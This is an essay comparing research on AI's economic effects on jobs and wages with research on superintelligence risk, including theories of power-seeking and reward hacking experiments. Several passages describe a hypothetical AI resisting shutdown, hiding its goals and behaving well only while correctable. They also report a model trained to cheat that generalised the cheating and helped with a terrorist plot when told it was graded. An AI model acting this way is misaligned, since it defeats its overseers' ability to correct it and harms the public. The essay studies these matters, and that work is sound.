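# AI's economic disruption and superintelligence risk: which research is further along, and which problem should come first

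## The two problems and what makes a field of research mature

Two worries about artificial intelligence (AI) compete for researchers and money. *Economic disruption* is harm to workers and to the distribution of income as AI takes over paid tasks. It includes job loss, lower wages and a smaller share of income for labour. *Superintelligence risk* is the risk that AI far more capable than people acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. The worst outcomes are human extinction and permanent loss of control. Economists do most of the research on economic disruption. Computer scientists, joined by some mathematicians and philosophers, do most of the research on superintelligence risk, which they usually call AI safety or alignment research.

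The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses both problems. It synthesises the scientific evidence for policymakers without recommending policies (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*). How far research on each problem has advanced doesn't determine which should come first. Advanced research can be a reason to spend more on a problem, because remedies are ready to try, or to spend less, because other people are already handling it.

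### A scenario for each problem

Suppose an advertising agency hires ten graduates a year to write first drafts, and a language model becomes good enough to write them. The agency dismisses nobody, but the next year it hires only two graduates and has its senior writers edit the model's drafts. The other eight compete for work elsewhere with graduates whom other agencies did not hire, which pushes down starting pay. The savings go to the agency's owners or, through lower prices, to its clients. If law firms, banks and software companies do the same, wages become a smaller share of national income even though few people have lost their jobs. This may already be happening to a small degree. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise, says the report it summarises found early indications that demand for entry-level staff in creative professions is declining, though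 overall employment may not fall.

Economists often start with *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Copywriting has high exposure, but that alone does not determine what happens to copywriters. If AI makes drafts cost less to produce, an agency might cut its prices, win more clients and hire more people.

The superintelligence scenario needs a more capable machine. Suppose a company trains a system to raise some score, then puts it in charge of research, where it outperforms all the staff. Training has left the system with a goal that resembles what the company wanted but differs from it. Whatever the goal is, the system will achieve more of it if it keeps running and has more money and computers, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. It also has a reason to behave well while engineers can still correct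 it. By the time anyone notices the mismatch, the system controls the company's accounts and contractors are following its instructions.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reduces the argument behind such stories to a few premises: that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that they can do so in the not-too-distant future, and that unless they are careful about its goals, the machine may put those goals ahead of human welfare. Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to AI safety, grants that nobody has strictly proved the premise about goals. He answers the common objection that a language model has no body by arguing that it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it.

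*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system is one whose goals conflict with those intentions. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the 2026 report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is relevant to both problems because a system that could do nearly all paid work would upend the labour market and might also be hard to control.

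Foundations and others who choose between problems use three more terms. *Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. *Tractability* is how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. *Marginal value* is the good done by the next unit of money or work, rather than the average over all units. If a field's first ten million dollars paid for its best ideas, the next ten million will do less good than the average.

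### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Writers often call economic disruption a "near-term" problem and superintelligence risk a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels run together four separate matters:

- capabilities: whether an issue arises from current AI or from much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future;
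- certainty: whether researchers understand the issue fairly well or are speculating;
- extremity: whether to study harms of every size or only the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and authors switch between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy work, which defines near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

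This confusion has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence by citing survey data showing that most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how tractable work on the risk is today. The labels also don't fit some topics. For example, an unfair algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations, which combines a present capability with a distant impact.

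Häggström proposes dropping the labels, even for writers who use them strictly for dates, because calling something "long-term" invites confusion when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. The most respected forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years.

On Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, the two problems overlap more than the labels "near-term" and "long-term" suggest. Economic disruption ranges from a year of reduced work for junior copywriters, which current systems could cause, to the end of most paid work, which would take far more capable ones. Superintelligence risk is uncertain and involves very advanced AI and extreme harm, but its timing is an open question, and Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, doubts that mass unemployment has to come first.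 It is clearer to call each problem by its own name. When an author uses "near-term" or "long-term", it helps to ask which of the four dimensions they mean.

### No standard scale of maturity

Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a field is mature. In *Assessing the maturity of a research area*, Keathley-Herring, Van Aken and colleagues (2016) narrowed 23,704 search results to 123 papers that assessed the development of some field. Only one of the 123 defined maturity, as the extent to which an area "has built a cumulative knowledge base". Most of the others took the meaning for granted, and the papers tended to measure things that are easy to count, such as the number of publications. Their framework, built from these papers, has nine dimensions and 24 criteria, and a field can be more mature on some than on others. The US National Academies likewise concluded that each discipline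 has its own signs of health, and that numerical indicators alone cannot measure that health.

The best-known account of how a science matures comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an immature science has competing schools with their own procedures and theories, and their members spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves the shared problems so impressively that researchers elsewhere adopt its solution as a model, or paradigm. They then agree on which puzzles to tackle and what a good answer looks like. Some alignment researchers call their own field "pre-paradigmatic" in this sense.

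Kuhn's idea has been hard to measure. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, recount several attempts. An index of how quickly citations go out of date turned out to track the growth of the literature. Dissertation length worked better, on the theory that people who agree on the basics need fewer words. Their own method analyses the vocabulary of about 168,000 articles in eight disciplines, and it separates the natural sciences from the social sciences. But a shared vocabulary is evidence that researchers agree, and they can agree on something false. Disagreement is also weak evidence that a field is immature. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, cites historical work showing that controversy is common at the frontier of every field, and other work that found similar levels of consensus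 in physics and sociology.

Engineers use a more practical scale, technology readiness levels, which NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived in 1974 and which now runs from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, a technology at level 1 is taking its first step from basic science towards an application, and one at level 9 works smoothly as part of a larger system, as fuel cells did on the space shuttle. The scale rates individual technologies, so a major improvement to the fuel cell would start at level 1 while the old design stayed at 9. It therefore suits particular remedies better than whole fields. Innovation Fund Denmark (2019) publishes a similar nine-level scale for how ready society is to take up a project or intervention, which would suit a retraining scheme or a new benefit.

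Defence experts interviewed for *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying the readiness of AI systems, judged the engineering scale an ineffective metric for AI. The paper proposes a new scale with minimum thresholds for alignment, justified confidence and three other qualities. In its case studies, some commercially mature systems dropped from level 9 to level 1, so wide use of a system is poor evidence that it is safe.

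### Five tests

These schemes overlap enough to suggest five tests that both fields can take.

1. **Definition.** Do researchers agree on the problem well enough that two of them would count the same cases?
2. **Measurement.** Can different teams measure it and get similar answers?
3. **Causes.** Is there evidence of what produces the harm, from an experiment or from a comparison that rules out rival explanations?
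4. **Forecasts.** Have researchers made predictions in advance and checked them against events?
5. **Remedies.** Has anyone tried the proposed solutions, with a proper comparison, in conditions like those in which they would have to work?

The list is a choice, and someone else might add funding or the number of trained specialists. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of basketball statistics, sets a precedent for it by rating lines of research on measurement, prediction, causal estimation, prescription and the testing of a decision rule in use. Two of its rules are also useful here. Several reports of one study count as one piece of evidence, and a model's estimate of what would have happened does not count as establishing a cause.

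A field can meet some criteria for maturity without meeting them all. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many safety researchers would probably accept a broad definition of their field, as any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, but in practice treat much of that work as marginal. Researchers agree more on the research agenda. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. They agree less on what would count as an answer, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is still proposing basic rules of evidence, such as registering a study's plan before running it.

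Researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 of them. Only 38% tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and 68% test a model in isolated single exchanges, which is not how people use AI where safety matters most. For AI agents, which act over many steps, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks cover a broad range of risks but their methods are immature; 34 of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it classifies run in a sealed-off test environment. Economists have better data, because statistical offices have published employment and wage figures for decades. However, those figures do not record whether AI caused a particular change, so economists can measure the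 harm well and still have poor evidence about its causes.

The tests also favour research on problems that have already begun. Economists can compare last year's unemployment forecast with this year's figure, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way. Safety researchers have to test predictions about lesser events instead, such as whether a model will deceive its overseers in an experiment. A low mark on forecasts may therefore reflect the subject more than the quality of the work, but the uncertainty is just as great in either case.

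### Ground covered and ground remaining

All five tests measure how far a field has come, not how far it still has to go. Kuhn thought that only the first measure made sense for science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that science progresses by solving puzzles, with no ideal true theory at the end to measure against. A practical problem does have an end point, which is reached when the harm has been stopped or prevented.

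Cancer research would do well on every test. It has agreed definitions, national registries, known causes and thousands of controlled trials, but many cancers still kill most of the people who get them. The saw-toothed nozzle edges that make some jet engines quieter went from basic concept to commercial airliners in about seven years, according to NASA. Cancer researchers have made far more progress than the nozzle engineers needed to, but still have much more left to do.

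The same could hold for AI. Economists might measure job losses precisely and still have no solution that voters will pay for. Alignment might need only one good idea, or it might be harder than anything engineers have attempted. In 2024, Häggström saw no convincing plan for it. Researchers can't estimate how much work remains without knowing how hard the problem is, and in a young field nobody knows that yet. The work can also grow, because more capable AI systems can take over more tasks and become harder to oversee, so a field may advance every year and still fall behind.

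### Asilomar, January 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, brought economists and alignment researchers together at Asilomar in California. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attended and published his impressions in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He was an outsider to both fields, and the organisers discouraged reports of who said what. His account is almost ten years old, but it describes both groups in the same week.

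Most of the economists seemed convinced that technological unemployment was real, important and already happening. A few cited Daron Acemoglu's recent paper *Robots and Jobs*, which compared local labour markets across the United States. It estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6 percent. Before 1990, the areas that robots later affected most had followed similar trends to other areas, which strengthens the case that robots were the cause. The economists therefore had a defined harm, a measurement and some causal evidence. But the evidence concerned robots, and they used an analogy with horses to extend it to AI in general. The stirrup and the railway had increased the number of horses, while the car had reduced it. Inventions can similarly complement workers or replace them, but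 the economists could not tell from the analogy which AI would do.

Their remedy was retraining, particularly teaching people such as unemployed truck drivers to write software. Alexander wanted to ask how this would work when 30 to 50% of pupils fail high-school algebra, although an article about Kentucky coal miners who had become web developers made him less sure of this objection. He also wondered whether economists who go to AI conferences are a biased sample, so he checked a standing poll of prominent economists and found them uncertain but leaning the same way. A year later, in Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), he reviewed the evidence at length, still as a non-expert. He leaned towards the view that technological unemployment had not yet arrived, but found the question less settled than the mood at Asilomar had suggested.

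The alignment researchers had more elaborate remedies and much less evidence. Their leading idea was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the system infers a goal from the behaviour it observes, so it could in principle learn human values by watching people. Slate Star Codex lists two difficulties. People often act against their own values, and they may not have a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes. A machine that assumes they have one could predict their actions well while failing to learn their morality.

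The other proposal was uncertainty about reward. The system would treat its reward signal as incomplete information about its goal. If a person then reached for the off switch, the system would treat that as evidence that the person had information it lacked, and would have less reason to resist. The technical people at the conference thought this was possible only with a ground-up redesign of reinforcement learning, which would place it near the bottom of NASA's scale. The problem it addressed was also theoretical. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had predicted that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to resist being turned off, but in his notes Alexander mentions no measurement of that tendency in a working system.

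So the economists of 2017 were ahead on definition, measurement and causes. In Alexander's account, neither group presented a forecast that had come true or a remedy that had passed a controlled trial. The alignment researchers had designed solutions before they had a machine that showed the problem. Alexander saw a point in this, because if uncertainty about reward required rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up, researchers had to study it early, while the field could still adopt it.

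## What theory has established about each problem

At Asilomar in 2017, the economists could not tell whether AI would complement workers or replace them. Economists have a theory that states the conditions for each outcome, based on the tasks within a job, and they can quantify it. The theory behind superintelligence risk began as a philosophical argument about what a machine with almost any goal would have reason to do, and researchers have only recently started to make it quantitative.

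### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor did much to develop the task model, in which each job is a bundle of tasks and machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs. For example, a language model might take over the four hours a copywriter spends drafting an advertisement, but not the two spent talking to the client or the four spent revising and presenting the result.

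*Displacement* cuts the human work on each advertisement from ten hours to six. But cheaper advertisements bring more orders, and every extra order needs someone to talk to the client, revise and present. Economists call this the *productivity effect*. The agency must sell two-thirds more advertisements before its copywriters work as many hours as they used to. AI can also create *new tasks*, such as checking the model's drafts for false claims. If checking takes an hour, each advertisement needs seven hours of human work, and sales need to grow by only 43%.

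In the model, whether workers gain or lose depends on how much cheaper the machine is, how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and how quickly new tasks appear. A machine only slightly cheaper than human labour is bad for workers, because it displaces as many hours of work as a much cheaper one but hardly lowers prices.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the task model to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The estimate relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up savings across an economy. If AI affects 5% of the economy's tasks, measured by value, and makes them 10% cheaper, then the same resources produce about 0.5% more. The general formula is:

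productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from research that estimated about 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

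Acemoglu's estimate is the product of two inputs, so readers who disagree with it can see which number to dispute. Doubling both inputs quadruples the gain to about 2.6%. There is good reason to update them, since they came mostly from research on AI systems released by 2023, which were much weaker than today's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the same two factors but uses more recent studies and a wider range of occupations.

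*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that the formula leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which Acemoglu dismisses in a sentence. According to the essay, productivity growth could double just from more fields coming to rely on computing-intensive methods. Productivity that grows at 1% a year rises by about 10% in a decade, and at 2% by about 22%, a difference much larger than Acemoglu's 0.66%. Acemoglu states that the calculation assumes AI works through cost savings on individual tasks, and it is sound under that assumption. But it is a poor guide to the total effect if AI also changes how fast people make discoveries.

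### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) keep the task framework but ask what happens as automation nears completion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into units such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, which are much smaller than the tasks in a job description. They rank these units by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can perform every unit below a complexity threshold, which rises over time much as computing power has.

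Tasks in the model are complements, meaning that production needs all of them and doing more of one barely makes up for a shortage of another. Wages therefore stay high as long as the tasks only people can do are the scarce ones. Suppose machines can do a share *s* of all tasks, and there are *K* units of capital for each worker, with one unit doing as much as one worker on any task a machine can perform. Labour is scarcer than capital if 1/(1−*s*), the labour available for each human task, is less than *K*/*s*, the capital available for each automated one. That holds while *s* is below *K*/(*K*+1). Past that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some people do tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to the rental price of a machine that does the same work.

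A numerical example shows how sharp the fall can be. Each worker has four units of capital, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is one half. Output per worker is then 1/[*s*²/4 + (1−*s*)²] until *s* reaches 80%, and the wage is the output one more unit of labour would add.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
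|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks when slightly more than half of all tasks are automated, then falls by more than half. At 80% automation, only people do the remaining fifth of tasks, yet they earn no more than a machine does.

More capital raises the danger point. With nine units of capital per worker, it comes when machines can do 90% of tasks, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. But the danger point, *K*/(*K*+1), is always less than one, so if machines can do every task, no amount of capital will make labour scarce again.

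In their four simulations, growth and wages depend heavily on how complex tasks can be and how quickly machines learn to do them. In the first, complexity has no limit, and enough hard tasks always remain for people. Output and wages keep growing at about the pace they have in rich countries over the past century. In the second and third, complexity has a ceiling, as it would if the computing capacity of the human brain is finite. Machines reach that ceiling in 20 years in one and five years in the other. In both, growth becomes about ten times faster and wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

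Acemoglu and the full-automation models disagree mainly about technology. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect less than 5% of tasks within a decade, while the two AGI scenarios assume it will be able to do all tasks within five or 20 years. Korinek and Suh's model also has wages rising when machines can do only a few tasks. Economic theory can't determine which assumption about technology is right.

In much of the earlier literature, new tasks give displaced workers something to do, but Korinek and Suh think new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Someone who writes prompts for a language model, for example, has to decide what they want, write it down, read the output and judge it, all of which people did before language models existed. If machines can do each of these tasks, they can do the new job too. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages could still keep growing, even when full automation is technically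 possible, if society reserved enough jobs for people, as it might for judges and priests.

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a chapter in which Restrepo shows labour's share of income approaching zero even though people keep some economic role. Wages in that model tend towards the cost of the computation needed to replicate a worker's skills. Workers could still earn a good income from a tiny share of a vastly larger economy, but almost all income would go to people who own capital. In another chapter, Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back growth however capable AI became. The editors told contributors to assume that AI matching the world's best minds already exists, so the chapters trace what would follow from such AI and offer no evidence that it is coming.

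### What economists say they are missing

Some of the economists who built these models have also listed what they can't yet explain. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets out 16 open questions, including what will happen to wages and employment, whether inequality will widen, what will limit growth, and how AI will interact with social safety nets. These questions cover nearly the whole subject of economic disruption, which suggests that theory has a framework for the problem but few settled answers.

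The draft also lists indicators that economists need, which are how easily machines can substitute for people in each occupation, how closely AI benchmark scores correspond to economic usefulness, and how much of any growth is due to AI. Even the share of human tasks that AI can perform, which drives all the models above, is hard to measure because the set of tasks people do keeps changing. The draft suggests that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. An economist in 1800 who knew this would happen might reasonably have predicted mass unemployment.

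The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), names nine "Grand Challenges". One is transition dynamics, or how the economy gets from its present state to a transformed one. Workers have most at stake in the transition, and a model of where wages end up is little help in predicting who will lose a job in the next five years or how long they will stay out of work. Official statistics are another obstacle. Agrawal and colleagues describe a chapter by Coyle and Poquiz on how gross domestic product misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services.

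In 2026 the researchers who wrote the agenda helped to organise a public statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI" (Forbes, 2026).

### Why a machine might seek power

The central idea in the theory of superintelligence risk is *instrumental convergence*, which means that staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping options open help with almost any goal. The research system that resisted shutdown in the earlier scenario illustrates this. Bostrom inferred in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.

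Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, placed this idea inside a longer argument. Its six premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; that developers will have strong incentives to do so; that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; that some misaligned systems will seek power over people; that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Separating the premises lets critics say exactly where they disagree. It also shows how doubt accumulates. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 26% chance.

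The two standard accounts of where misaligned goals would come from are *goal misspecification* and *goal misgeneralisation*. In goal misspecification, developers reward something that differs from what they want. One experimental agent, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system, with the sole goal of curing cancer quickly, giving everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happens to fit its training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it reached a place with many keys. Engineers may miss either problem, because modern systems are hard to interpret and a misaligned one would have a reason to hide its goals.

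Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove part of the argument mathematically. They defined the power of a situation *s* as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from it:

Power(*s*) = (1−γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which is subtracted so that only future rewards count. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is an average over the different reward functions the agent might have. The paper proves that if the futures reachable from one situation include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first situation gives the agent at least as much power for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes.

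The proof depends on counting. For example, a patient agent might have to settle permanently in one of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. If every ranking of the states is equally likely, being switched off ranks first in only 1% of cases. In the other 99%, the agent does better by staying on.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Supporting a forecast of catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, a stronger claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

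A misaligned system isn't necessarily dangerous. One that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that modern training would produce either. When he gave the language model GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The standard examples of misgeneralisation, like the agent with the keys, mostly involve very simple systems.

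He makes three objections to the theorem. First, Turner and colleagues' result that many agents would avoid shutdown mostly explains why people could not stop a system that already aimed to disempower them, rather than why it would have that aim. Second, their definition of power also fits a system that gains power to help humanity. Third, a preference for keeping options open need not lead to conquest, since, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has pointed out, a world without free people may offer fewer options.

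Thorstad's next objection is that the threat would be easy to remove if the counting argument were right. Designers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, a Dreamland with 1,000 states would contain the agent's favourite state in about 91% of rankings, so most agents would choose to enter. Rejecting this conclusion because a clever agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike also means rejecting the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

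The last objection is the most damaging. Shuffling an agent's values reveals nothing about its actual values. Thorstad could help an old woman across the street or rob her, and a shuffled version of him would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of shuffled versions that do something terrible, but it wouldn't make the real Thorstad any more likely to do so, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Training doesn't pick an AI system's values at random either.

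### How a defender could reply

The best reply is to give up the counting argument and defend a narrower claim. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, and a single sufficiently capable one could be enough. The argument therefore doesn't need to hold for a wide range of agents, as Thorstad's test requires. But its defenders must then explain why training would produce even one such system and why other systems and people would not contain it.

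A defender can also separate knowing what is right from acting on it. GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan in conversation, but its answer doesn't show how a system would behave after long training in which breaking rules earned higher scores. *Mysteries of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a relevant Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. The model went on to cheat at other graded tasks. It still refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

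That result shows that misgeneralisation is not just a quirk of simple systems. But it also partly supports Thorstad, since the bad behaviour stayed within tasks that looked graded. Good behaviour can also spread. When OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty to a model's usual programme, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models ...*.

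Thorstad is right that neither the informal argument nor the theorem shows that catastrophe is likely, though he hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that it is unlikely. Both sides need a theory of which goals and habits training produces.

### Towards a theory of what training favours

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (RL). A trait spreads during RL if the attempts that display it tend to score better. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups, and they want it to give researchers a common way to compare and test the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject.

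The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and one such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that. This is plausible because more varied training gives narrow strategies less practice. If a run of 10,000 rounds is spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the same run covers 1,000 kinds, the trick gets ten rounds. A habit of guessing what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 rounds in both cases.

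An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis and adds a rough law. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over, and the boundary is almost a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* put more weight on the starting point, because training amplifies traits that are already common. The two ideas are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Developers could change the mix of training tasks or focus on a model's character before reinforcement learning begins.

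Reward-seeking does not by itself imply the takeover in Carlsmith's argument. A system that seeks a high score might try to seize control of whatever produces the score, or it might just do what its grader scores highly. The theory also does not yet cover how strong reward-seeking would be in a system more capable than its overseers.

### Comparing the two bodies of theory

Economic theory is more precise than theory about superintelligence risk. Acemoglu derives his 0.66% figure from a few inputs that anyone can look up and change, and Korinek and Suh can state the exact share of automated tasks at which wages start to fall. Turner and colleagues can prove that one situation offers more power than another for most shuffled rewards, but they cannot say how likely a real system is to seek power. Bostrom does not say how many he means by "many intelligent agents." The economists also share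 a framework, so when they disagree, they can trace the disagreement to one assumption. Thorstad and the people he criticises have not yet agreed on what instrumental convergence would have to mean.

The two fields are closer in how testable their predictions are. Acemoglu's estimate, a productivity gain of less than 0.07% a year, is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth. A decade of normal growth would therefore barely confirm it, although a clear AI-driven boom would refute it. Korinek and Suh predict a wage collapse only if automation is nearly complete, but economists could watch for falling wages alongside rising output as an early sign.

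Researchers can test theories about how training affects a model in weeks. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one model became more inclined to please its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no effect. One replication from a training course doesn't overturn the original finding, but it shows that claims of this kind can fail when tested. Researchers have no safe way to test the larger claim that a superintelligent system would disempower humanity.

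The worst cases in the two theories share a premise, that AI will come to do nearly everything people can. Evidence against that premise would weaken both. The theories differ on how the machines will then behave. Korinek and Suh model machines as capital that works for whoever rents it. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, this obedience can't be taken for granted. If machines don't obey, an economist's forecast of how owners and workers divide income no longer applies. The economists' agenda does include AI safety among its challenges, and the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce has a chapter on how much to invest in it. Safety researchers could also use ideas from economics. Jones's bottlenecks, such as slow physical experiments and the need for human cooperation, might delay a machine trying to gain power as well as a company trying to develop a drug, but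 Carlsmith doesn't mention them in his six premises.

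## Controlled experiments on productivity and on model behaviour

Acemoglu's estimate uses a figure from experiments, which found that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. In such randomised trials, researchers decide by lottery who may use AI, or which tasks a person may use it for, so that on average the two groups differ only in the use of AI. Alignment researchers can go further, because they can copy a model, change one thing in its training and compare the copies. Experiments in both fields therefore give strong evidence about causes, but the trials measure hours and quality rather than jobs, and the models tested are not superintelligent.

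### Trials of AI at work

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is the newest trial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that gives a language model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task, so the figure may not hold for other work.

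METR tried this design because its previous one had stopped working. In the first version, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

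The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut is 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the slowdown seen in early 2025 seems to have gone.

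However, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new data as unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Of those who did join, 30 to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

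Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial finds no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

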